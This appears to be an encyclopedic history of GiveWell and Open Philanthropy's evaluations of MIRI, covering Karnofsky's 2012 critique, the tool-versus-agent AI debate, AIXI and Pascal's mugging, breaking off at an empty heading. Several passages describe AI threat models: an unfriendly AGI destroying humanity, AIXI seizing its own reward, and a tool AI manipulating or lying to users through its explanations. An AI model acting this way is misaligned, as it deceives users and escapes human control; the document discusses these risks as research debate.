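# GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's Evaluations of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012 to 2017

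## MIRI, GiveWell and the problem of judging research done outside universities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has worked since the early 2000s on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence. Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or SI. GiveWell investigates charities and publishes its reasons for recommending them or not. Between 2012 and 2017, GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of it, publicly evaluated MIRI several times. In 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained why donors should not fund MIRI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned technical reviews of MIRI's papers. The reviews were largely unfavourable, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. A year later it gave MIRI $3.75 million, citing one very positive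 review.

The episode is an unusually well documented case of a funder trying to judge research that universities, journals and public agencies had mostly not already judged. The difficulty of doing so was already clear in 2010 and 2011, when Karnofsky and the institute first talked.

### The Singularity Institute before 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist with no university degree, founded SI on 27 July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that SI's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was SI's name for a very powerful AI whose goals are compatible with what humans want. At first the founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. MIRI's chief executive recounted in 2024 that they had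 assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such a system safe.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) summarizes the reasoning. Machines overtake people in one domain after another. Once they are better than people at designing AI, they can improve themselves repeatedly, which might quickly produce agents vastly more intelligent than any human. The outcome depends on those agents' goals, so somebody should work out beforehand how to give them stable and beneficial ones.

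SI spent much of 2006 to 2012 building an audience. It ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology that began at Stanford in 2006 and by 2011 drew about 1,000 people, with speakers including Peter Norvig of Google and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. It also founded Less Wrong, an online forum on rationality that grew out of a very long series of essays by Yudkowsky and had over 100,000 visitors a month. SI produced less research. The plan lists six key publications from eleven years, including Yudkowsky's manuscript on decision theory and his chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes. SI had just put most of the others online, and very little of its work had passed peer review.

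MIRI was a small organisation. According to Karnofsky's notes of a February 2011 interview, its staff told GiveWell that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They listed four full-time employees, the best paid of whom was Yudkowsky at $80,000, and a changing group of fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month.

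Money usually came from a few rich supporters. Brandon Reinhart, a Less Wrong reader with no ties to SI, went through its tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) and found that three people had together given $323,000 in 2007. He thought the finances were sound and decided to donate. But he could learn nothing about the research from tax forms, and he ended by asking how donors could verify the value of that core work. One of his suggestions for investigating further was to contact GiveWell.

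### GiveWell and GiveWell Labs

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, both former hedge fund analysts, had started GiveWell in 2007 because they could not find out which charities did the most with a donation. Their method suited charities whose effects researchers can measure, such as those that provide mosquito nets in countries with malaria. GiveWell asked each charity what evidence it had that its programme worked, what the programme cost, and whether the charity had "room for more funding", meaning that it could put more money to good use. GiveWell published the answers.

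Many of GiveWell's readers belonged to what became effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. The name came into use only at the end of 2011. In its August 2011 plan, SI still called this the "optimal philanthropy" community, and listed it among the groups whose support SI should cultivate because they shared many of its values.

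GiveWell's method was poorly suited to evaluating a research institute concerned with machines that did not yet exist, but GiveWell loosened the method in September 2011. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) described two constraints on the existing work. GiveWell ruled out charities outside the areas it had chosen in advance, and it had to favour charities that could absorb almost any sum, because it could not predict how much money its recommendation would bring in. GiveWell Labs would drop both constraints and consider any giving opportunity in any sector. It would take about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, with the rest going to international aid. Donors who trusted GiveWell to find good opportunities had already pledged at least $1 million.

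Labs would therefore have money of its own to give, and a funder has to decide what it is paying for. General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on any of its work, rather than on one named project. Good Ventures' *GiveWell — General Support* records that the foundation gave GiveWell itself $50,000 in December 2011 to use as it saw best. A funder making this kind of grant is relying on the people and their judgment, since it has not settled what they will do.

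### How outsiders judge research

A donor who wants to fund malaria vaccine research does not usually read the immunology, because other people have already read it. A university examined the researcher for a doctorate, and a department compared her with rivals before hiring her. Her papers went through peer review. In this process, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous, who report on whether it is correct, new and worth publishing, and an editor decides. When she applied to a public agency for a grant, a panel of scientists ranked her proposal against others. The donor sees only the degree, the post, the list of papers and the grant. These are credentials, signs of competence that outsiders rely on because they cannot judge the work themselves.

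Credentials of this sort have familiar weaknesses. Reviewers miss errors, and they can be hard on ideas that sound strange. A paper may also be correct but useless, which matters to a donor who cares about results. These credentials depend on a field with enough people who understand the subject, have no stake in the answer and will spend the time reviewing.

SI had few of these signs. In November 2011 a user called quartz started a Less Wrong thread on SI's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", claiming that essentially no academics believed SI was doing high-quality research. Carl Shulman, an SI researcher, conceded that the institute had no PhDs on its staff and was not well integrated with academia. But he wrote that the philosopher David Chalmers had called the decision theory work a major advance, though Chalmers was frustrated that SI had not explained it better to specialists. Shulman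 added that Nick Beckstead, a philosophy doctoral student at Rutgers University, had reported that talks with SI staff greatly helped his own work.

This praise should carry some weight with a donor, because a philosopher of Chalmers's standing had looked at the work and been impressed. But it is much weaker evidence than the judgment of a whole field. An employee relayed it second-hand, and it came largely from philosophers, while the claim in question was about artificial intelligence.

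Part of the shortage was SI's own choice. Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director that November, explained why in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, posted under his forum name (lukeprog, 2011). He argued that more people read good blog posts than journals, that getting a paper into a journal takes dozens of hours of polishing and a delay of four months to two years, and that reviewers are averse to anything that sounds weird. For people trying to solve hard problems quickly, he thought, most of the effort would be wasted. This is a reasonable account of the burden on authors, but it omits the value of journals to readers who cannot check the mathematics. SI had recognised that value in its own strategic plan, which named more published research as a way to gain credibility and raise funds.

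Secrecy made SI's research even harder to judge. Shulman wrote that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building a general AI, because it might help someone build a dangerous one. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, bryjnar, pointed out that SI needed people to take it seriously but might be unwilling to show them the evidence that could persuade them. Muehlhauser replied that quite a lot of the research could be done in the open, and he fully agreed that people would think SI lacked rigour until it published more.

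### First contacts

GiveWell's readers had asked several times what it thought of SI. GiveWell first answered publicly in *Singularity Summit*, a short blog post that Karnofsky wrote in June 2010. He wrote that he knew the subject only from reading Less Wrong and its sister blog and from speaking with SI's president, Michael Vassar. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think SI was a strong opportunity for a donor. He was open to changing his mind in either direction and said he would attend that year's Summit.

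Karnofsky explained his reasons in the comments. Supporters of work on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival) often argue that the stakes are so large that even a tiny chance of helping justifies a donation. It bothered him that this argument would sound equally good whatever the facts about the project and the people running it. He preferred projects that expect tangible results in the short or medium term, since those are more accountable and "more prone to reality checks". SI's work offered no such results, so if its theories were useless, it might be decades before anyone found out.

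Beckstead, the same doctoral student, answered him with an analogy to voting. One vote in an American swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting is not foolish. If some effort had the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point, the expected reduction would be one in a billion, and funding it need not be foolish either. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities alone did not trouble him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the number. But he refused to accept "Pascal's Mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger with no evidence promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. The probability in that case has no basis, and the reward outweighs it only because people cannot assign a small enough number.

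Beckstead then objected that one can often be sure a probability is above some minimum without knowing its value. That is true, so the question becomes whether SI's chance of success had such a minimum. Karnofsky found the case for the existing charities so uncompelling that he could not comfortably name a minimum. Six years later Open Philanthropy made Beckstead the main investigator of its first grant to MIRI.

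The February 2011 interview was more practical. Jasen Murray and others described a scattered programme: theoretical work on AI that can rewrite its own code while keeping its goals, attempts to get papers into academic venues, two popular books on rationality by Yudkowsky, and Vassar's plan for a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. SI had no immediate plans for spending much more money. Staff mentioned possible uses, including better living and working space, Vassar's panel, and a future project to build a Friendly AI, which could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the team existed. SI was therefore not yet asking for a recommendation, so Karnofsky instead considered whether to tell its existing donors to carry on or stop.

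He told the staff that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could threaten human existence. His intuition was that their particular work would not help, but he said "My intuitions don't matter much" because he knew so little about AI research. He relied instead on the behaviour of people who should have been better judges. The famous ones mostly ignored SI's arguments, and the well-placed people he knew personally disagreed with SI much as he did. Many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed SI's ability to carry out its mission.

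This is thin evidence, as Karnofsky partly recognized. He said he had seen few decisive answers to SI's arguments, but that this might be only because the people best placed to answer were not paying attention. The same inattention weakens the case against SI, because researchers who never looked at its arguments can't be counted as having rejected them.

He proposed another test. If SI's people had rare insight and ability, they should be able to produce something "impressive", meaning something many have tried to do and few have managed, such as patents, publications or products that sell. SI's existing publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he doubted. He suggested benign applications such as speech recognition or translation software. SI agreed about journals and prestigious affiliations but was wary of products, because general knowledge about building AI might bring the dangerous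 kind closer. A good translation program would also have shown that the staff were capable without showing whether their theory of Friendly AI was any use.

The best endorsement SI could offer came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had searched the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published their exchange, which consisted of a telephone call on 10 May and six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, later one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on MIRI and a founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

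Karnofsky said he was "struggling for a way to evaluate the SIAI team", because he saw few technical credentials or accomplishments among its members. Tallinn, a programmer for most of his life, vouched that they were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But he had opened the call by saying that he had limited knowledge of their research output, and that their most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem. As an able programmer, he could tell whether they were clever, but he could say little about whether SI's papers were any good.

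They also disagreed about how to act on so little knowledge. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the situation to facing a bomb that one had better try to defuse. Amodei doubted the comparison because there might be no bomb, or it might be so different from what SI imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky compared the effort to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought that by the time the knowledge mattered, someone would probably have tools to produce it far more efficiently.

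Most of the emails discussed a technical question, whether an advanced AI could simply report its conclusions as Google Maps does. Karnofsky would develop this idea in 2012 as "tool AI". He argued for it with some confidence, although he had said his own intuitions did not matter much. By late June he had concluded that he and Tallinn differed more over philosophy, and over how people would use such a system, than over computer science. If he was right, his lack of technical training mattered less than he had told SI in February. Still, he said that either a persuasive argument on the substance or "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I" would change his mind about SI.

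Whether SI could use more money also remained an open question. In its August 2011 plan, SI said that if fundraising grew by $500,000, it would hire two more full-time researchers, run a summer programme for mathematically gifted young people, and offer prizes for solving important problems. But when a reader asked Karnofsky in January 2012 whether his view had changed, he stood by all three points of his 2010 post. He added that SI's representatives had since implied that they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining to him in detail how they would use it.

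## The 2012 objections to the Singularity Institute's argument, and its answers

By May 2012 Karnofsky had come to give his own intuitions about AI more weight. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on Less Wrong, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell Labs did not plan to recommend SI. Part of the post criticised SI as an organisation, but much of it argued about AI itself. He had talked at length with SI's supporters and with sceptics he considered well informed, and had concluded that his objections were not just a layman's misunderstandings. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend SI, but he said the specific arguments were his alone.

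Karnofsky did not claim to have refuted SI, because he thought its arguments were too vague to refute. He wanted SI to say which of several possible answers it would defend. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought some of the complaints were correct and the others were mistaken for reasons SI had never clearly explained in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. Yudkowsky answered that complaint in June, and Muehlhauser replied to the whole post point by point in July.

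### SI's case as Karnofsky understood it

Karnofsky reconstructed the argument as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, and would act to maximize that score. People could not stop it, so their fate would depend on which outcomes scored highest. The things people value are a tiny part of everything a machine could pursue, so a function written without great care would leave them out, and the resulting "Unfriendly" AI would essentially wipe out humanity. Someone therefore had to develop a theory of Friendliness first, and either use it to build a Friendly AI or give it to whoever built the first AGI.

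Karnofsky had some familiar doubts about SI's argument. AGI might be far off, or less powerful than SI supposed. It might also prefer bargaining with people to attacking them, much as people might bargain with mosquitoes if they could, having never managed to eradicate them. But he wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found SI's scenario likely enough to be worth investing in. He pressed three other objections, which he thought SI had not publicly addressed.

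### Whether a Friendly AI would be safe

Karnofsky imagined that SI had built an AGI and had a formal argument, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people, that its utility function was Friendly. If SI then switched the machine on and let it reshape the world, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI would produce at over 90%.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He borrowed an analogy from Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof is wrong or that their formal definition of "secure" missed something. Karnofsky thought the danger with AGI was greater. The programmers might fail to translate their values into the formal definition, or they might translate them perfectly and find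 that the values themselves led to an unforeseen catastrophe. Or the utility function might be fine, but the machine's model of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after the machine had greatly changed its surroundings. On SI's own view, even a small error would probably be fatal. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that SI was proposing to risk the world on a theory without any experiments.

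Yudkowsky (2012) objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that this misunderstood the purpose of the proof. SI wanted to prove that an AI would keep the same goals as it rewrote its own code. He thought that an AI without such a proof was certain to end in disaster, while an AI with one might work. Most of the safety would have to come from choosing the right thing to prove, because most goals that look sensible at first would still lead an AI that pursued them stably to kill everyone. If Karnofsky imagined that SI was relying on proof alone, then his 90% estimate of the chance of disaster was too low. But if he had allowed for a serious effort to choose the right goals and catch errors, Yudkowsky asked how he could know in advance what all those able people would miss, and added that human values are complicated but only finitely so.

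This is a fair criticism of the number, which Karnofsky had not derived from anything, but a weaker answer to the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky added that he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had 200 years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses, but Karnofsky's objection was that the penalty for a wrong guess is total when the agent is all-powerful.

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and suggested further ways to fail, such as an AI's values changing for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what the world contains. But he argued that Karnofsky's pessimism counted against SI only if someone had a safer alternative. To use invented figures, suppose that an agent AI built without any theory of Friendliness would end in disaster 99 times out of 100, and that the best possible theory would reduce this to 92. Anyone who was going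 to build an agent anyway should want the theory. It would do harm only if it encouraged people to build agents when they would otherwise have built something much safer.

Karnofsky replied that his objection held even if tool AI, the alternative he favoured, turned out to be no safer. There might, he said, be safer approaches that SI had not thought of, or that only future tools would make possible, and SI was promoting one particular approach. Muehlhauser answered that comparing approaches was part of the work SI intended for its Friendly AI researchers. He thought they were talking past each other, and they did not discuss the point further.

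### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky's alternative, which he had discussed with Tallinn the year before, was a system that works like Google Maps. Google Maps scores several possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The software is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it has no reason to trick him into taking one. He called a system like this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which takes actions in the world to maximise something.

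Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions would also score well. An agent instead carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can display the answer and leave out the code that would execute it. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by itself, could just as easily list its candidate answers with a score for each.

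Karnofsky and Tallinn had earlier discussed a version written as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a utility function, uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky believed that only the prediction step required abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

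Karnofsky distinguished his proposed tool from "Oracle AI", a system SI had written about that only answers questions. In the discussions he had seen, an Oracle was either a hostile agent kept in confinement or one carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool would have no desires. It might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

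In 2011 he had told Tallinn that such a machine would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. In 2012 he argued that a tool would still be far safer than an agent, and extraordinarily useful. People could examine its reasoning and use it to test any utility function they might eventually want to give an agent. It might even help them so much with the problem of Friendliness that all earlier work on the subject would become pointless.

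Karnofsky had heard several arguments that AGI could not stay a tool. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code, and thought this process must produce an agent. He replied that programmers could stop the process after a fixed number of rounds and extract a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and tell its users what else to collect.

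The remaining argument was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals did. Karnofsky thought this was possible, but he doubted that a person reckless enough to do it would slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the remedy would be security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. Muehlhauser countered that even if the first six teams were careful and built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. But he acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that building tools would solve the whole problem.

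Karnofsky was bothered that SI had published almost nothing on any of this. The papers supporters recommended to him assumed that an AGI would be an agent, and one built goals into its definition of AI. Yudkowsky had once written that even a question-answering machine would need goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that it did not address his comparison with ordinary software.

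### Yudkowsky's answer on tool AI

Yudkowsky argued that the proposal sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. Google Maps uses shortcuts to find a good route instead of checking every possible one, so the result depends on the shortcuts as well as on the scoring. The shortcuts matter much more for harder problems. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that can solve every position in 20 or fewer. To find better solutions than people had found, a machine would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, which is much more than scoring a list of actions.

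He counted four parts of the design that nobody knew how to build: working out what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for a plan, and explaining the plan. The explanation worried him most. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check how the protein will fold. They would then have to trust the answer, which removes much of the benefit of having a person in the loop.

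The obvious remedy, having the machine prefer plans and explanations that people will understand, means that it chooses its words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the report accurate and the treatment free. A machine that scored its reports on how well things turned out, rather than on their accuracy, might instead tell useful lies. Yudkowsky presented these failures as possible, not certain, and argued that a rule for choosing explanations needs as much care as a rule for choosing actions. It would therefore need the same specialists, just as someone who can optimise sales for an orange company can do it for a banana company.

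This is the strongest part of his reply, because Karnofsky's argument depends on the display step being simple. Displaying a driving route is simple because everyone knows that drivers care about time and distance, but to display a plan to reorganise a country's economy, someone has to decide which of millions of consequences to mention.

Yudkowsky also denied that SI had been negligent in not discussing tool AI. He argued that it had not been the obvious answer for the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and that the leading AI textbook did not mention it in three and a half pages on the risks of AI. He added that most software does not work by making suggestions, but that people notice the programs that give them advice and overlook the rest. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

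Karnofsky granted that SI could not respond to every critique, but he thought it should have anticipated the stronger ones. The list of experts supports SI's defence on that narrow point, but it gives no reason to think tools unsafe. Yudkowsky himself allowed that a tool might be the best solution, and he said in a separate comment that he did not mean to deny completely that tools had some safety advantage.

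### The exchange over AIXI

The two men then tried to make the dispute more precise in the comments. Karnofsky chose AIXI as the example, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could have produced the inputs it has received, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Yudkowsky had praised Hutter for defining AIXI so clearly that, after discussions with SI, one could see that it would kill its users and seize control of its own reward.

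Karnofsky proposed turning an approximation of AIXI into a tool. The program would calculate the best policy from Hutter's equation, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no code for carrying it out. People would study the policy and adjust the program until the result looked safe and desirable, then carry out the policy by other means and repeat the process. They could automate more of it once they had enough confidence in the results. He claimed this would be better than working out a theory of Friendliness in advance, because the developers could learn from experiments.

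Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not do the first step. It predicts only its own inputs, a sequence of ones and zeros. The programs inside it might represent the world as atoms or as anything else, and nobody could tell which. Its designers could therefore give it goals about what it would observe but not about the world outside, and nobody yet knew how to fix this even for a very simple artificial universe. Printing the policy would also fail, because the policy would be a list of raw output signals.

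Answering questions about a plan's effects would be hard for any system. Suppose two plans would both get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A machine that has no information that people value music may not mention the difference. If it listed every effect instead, it would never finish.

Karnofsky explained that he was not recommending AIXI and had chosen it only because it was precise. He accepted that the problems Yudkowsky described were difficult, but pointed out that ordinary programmers keep solving them. Google Maps has limited inputs and does not think as he does, but its map shows him where it would send him and roughly why. He asked why developers of AGI should find it easier to prove a system safe in advance than to build a good interface and keep improving the program.

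Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its favourite comparison. He considered Google Maps very simple compared with a human brain. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be much harder to explain than those of Google Maps. He wanted programmers to be able to understand parts of a Friendly AI, but he expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and thought his plans might fail there.

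In his last comment in the exchange, Karnofsky conceded that AGI might well require methods very different from those of normal software. He still did not see why this favoured proof over tools, and he asked for examples of existing programs that developers had been unable to build using his approach. Another reader offered cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation system. Both are good examples of software that people must get right before using it, but Karnofsky had cited cryptography to show how often proofs of safety fail, so that example does not clearly favour either side.

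### How many assumptions SI's scenario needed

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that SI's work would matter only if many separate things turned out as SI expected. Computers were already far better than people at a steadily growing number of tasks. SI's theory seemed to need a sudden jump from specialised systems to an AGI. Without that jump, people might use powerful specialised tools to understand the problem far better than SI could in 2012, before any AGI existed, or the tools might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless.

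Karnofsky argued that even with a jump, Friendliness might not be a separate problem. As far as he knew, Watson's programmers could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Apple could judge Siri's only by whether people found it helpful. If developers always define intelligence this way, they may build in a good deal of Friendliness without a theory of it. He thought it over 90% likely that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. This estimate was separate from his earlier 90%, which assumed that someone had built a Friendly AI and switched it on.

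Muehlhauser answered by describing SI's mission more broadly. He said SI did not need to know how people would build AGI decades later, because part of its work was to find out which research would still be relevant. The case also did not depend on a sudden jump in intelligence. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people like. Research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and it should begin early because the mathematics might take a long time and companies had strong incentives to neglect the risk. The change could also be fast without such a jump. If computing power became plentiful before anyone wrote the right software, the world could go from one AI to 10 billion as quickly as people could copy the program.

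This version needs fewer assumptions, and Karnofsky agreed that several of his criticisms had less force against it. But he thought it made SI harder to fund. A group with a narrow aim, such as working out how to prove a utility function safe, can promise particular results, and a donor can check whether it delivers them and whether anyone else is better qualified to do so. A group that will do whatever reduces the risk from AI gives a donor much less to check, so the donor has to rely on the quality of its people. Karnofsky had a low opinion of SI's record in that respect.

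### Why he thought SI's work might raise the risk

Karnofsky concluded from these objections that SI's work would most probably have no effect, but if it did affect the chance of human extinction, he expected it to make extinction more likely. He believed that programmers normally build tools and can learn from each version before they give it more freedom. SI instead hoped to build an agent, or help others build one, and the agent would have to be right the first time.

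SI's work would worsen the risk only if its theory led someone who would otherwise have built a tool to build an agent instead. Karnofsky gave no example of such a person, and he had himself argued that the most reckless builders would ignore the theory. A careful builder might be tempted if SI's proofs inspired more confidence than they deserved. This is a real danger, but neither side had much evidence about how developers would behave. Yudkowsky answered that a developer choosing between a tool and an agent would need experts who understood the risks of each, and that SI existed to train and employ them. In his reply to both men, Karnofsky repeated that SI's approach would worsen the risk.

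### Pascal's mugging

Some of SI's supporters replied to these objections that even a weak SI deserved donations, because the stakes made a tiny chance of success worth paying for. Karnofsky had rejected this argument in 2010 as Pascal's Mugging.

By 2012 he had explained his reasons in two posts. He argued that people should combine a rough estimate of a charity's value with what they already know about how much good charities usually do, rather than take the estimate at face value. The rougher the estimate, the less it should change their minds. Suppose that the value of charities, on some scale, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone estimates a particular charity's value as X, with a standard error that is also X. Bayes' rule then gives a revised estimate of X/(1 + X²). If X is 1, the revised estimate is 0.5. If X is 1,000, it is about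 0.001. So a more extravagant claim should move a donor less if its uncertainty grows in proportion.

The result depends on the bell curve, which makes extremely valuable charities almost impossible from the start. If a few charities are thousands of times better than the average, the correction should be much milder. The correction should also be milder when someone has good grounds for thinking the chance of success is above some minimum, as Beckstead had argued in 2010.

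SI's leaders did not defend the argument from tiny chances either. Karnofsky noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected it and believed that people should support SI only if it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. Muehlhauser wrote that SI did not consider the probability of a large impact tiny. Yudkowsky also warned against the opposite mistake of treating a claim as improbable because its consequences are large. Global warming has enormous consequences, but it follows from ordinary physics, so nobody should demand extraordinary evidence before accepting it.

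After setting aside the argument about tiny probabilities, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky still disagreed about priorities. Muehlhauser quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that anyone concerned for humanity as a whole should make reducing existential risk a dominant consideration. He also thought that SI should be compared mainly with other groups working on that problem. Karnofsky rejected the first claim and wanted to compare SI with every charity that asks for donations. He considered existential risk a promising area and planned to investigate it, but he did not think that being the only group working on a problem was a good reason for a group to receive support. He said donors who cared about the area could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor recommends a recipient. Muehlhauser at first warned that the institutions running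 such funds might not follow the donor's wishes, but he conceded the point after looking into it. Both men thought that their deeper differences had something to do with Pascal's Mugging, but they did not resolve those differences.

### Tool AI since 2012

Karnofsky had written that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", and for some years this looked like a reasonable guess. The chatbots that became popular in 2022 and 2023 had far more general abilities than any earlier software, but they mostly wrote answers for people to use or ignore. In 2025 the leading companies began to sell agents as major products. OpenAI's Operator could use a web browser for a customer, and Anthropic's Claude Code could edit a programmer's files and run commands. By late 2026 the companies were building and selling their strongest models to do long tasks on their own.

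So the tool picture has been a poor forecast of what people would build. Tallinn foresaw why in 2011, when he told Karnofsky that a trivial "master" program could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. He also expected competition to push developers to reduce the time machines spent waiting for people. Modern agents work in much this way. A program calls the model, carries out the action it proposes, and returns the result so the model can propose the next step. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes a related danger. Language models that only plan and forecast may pose no direct threat to humanity, but a later agent could consult them, which would make it much more capable from the moment it had a goal.

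Parts of SI's picture have also held up poorly. Developers trained models on enormous amounts of data, released them, and corrected problems as they found them, rather than writing down a utility function and proving it safe before switching the machine on. This is closer to the development by experiment that Karnofsky expected. Many coding agents can also ask for approval before they run a command, so users can still choose to keep a step between calculating an action and executing it.

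None of this refutes his claim about safety, because a model that displays a plan may still be safer than the same model with permission to carry it out. But a safer option protects people only if developers and customers choose it, and since 2025 they have often chosen agents. Yudkowsky's worry about explanations also remains open, because it concerns plans too complicated for a person to check, and displaying such a plan does little to help.

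## The 2012 complaints about the organisation, and how the critic became a funder

Karnofsky spent much of the second half of his May 2012 post on SI's staff and management. GiveWell's usual criteria had let it avoid judging these, but SI was not repeating something that had worked before, so Karnofsky thought he had to weigh its general competence heavily. He relied only on information SI had made public, and he praised the staff for caring more about being right than being polite.

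### The complaints

SI had published an enormous amount of argument, and Karnofsky had read a large part of it without finding a clear answer to any of his three objections. Because one of SI's main goals was to make people aware of the danger from AI, he took the lack of clear answers as a sign of poor general competence.

He also expected better endorsements. He reasoned that SI's claims were enormously important if true, so a good case for them should have won over some impressive people. Supporters pointed to Peter Thiel and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky had watched both speak at the Singularity Summit and got the impression that they disagreed with SI. Thiel wanted innovation to go faster, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might have supported SI because they liked the Summit.

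He thought most charities lack the feedback that corrects people in other fields, so he liked to see them create their own. In 2011 he had urged SI to test itself by attempting something that outsiders would recognise as hard. It had not done so, and he had not seen it admit that it had fallen short. He welcomed its new strategic plan and monthly updates, but he found the goals in them either basic, such as designing a website, or vague, such as publishing more papers.

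The missing tests bothered him more because SI's staff and supporters often wrote as if they reasoned better than other people, and SI was setting up a separate group to teach rationality. Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, and disagreed with very little in them. But he thought they didn't prove that Yudkowsky was rational, just as writing enjoyable essays about basketball wouldn't prove that someone could play it. He considered successful companies, prestigious awards or clear innovations better evidence. He feared that without such evidence, SI would dismiss its critics as less rational and hire only people who already agreed with it.

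Karnofsky saw little connection between the Singularity Institute's goals and its activities. It wanted to build Friendly AI, or at least develop the theory for it, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and other projects. Yudkowsky, its main theorist, appeared to be writing popular books.

Finally, SI had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, or 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky thought a theft this large in such a small organisation showed a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation from SI.

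The theft is much better evidence about SI's bookkeeping than about its mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote in a later comment that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and that identifying good mathematical problems was a different skill. But donors were giving to the organisation that employed him, so they had reason to care whether it could look after their money.

### What would have changed his mind

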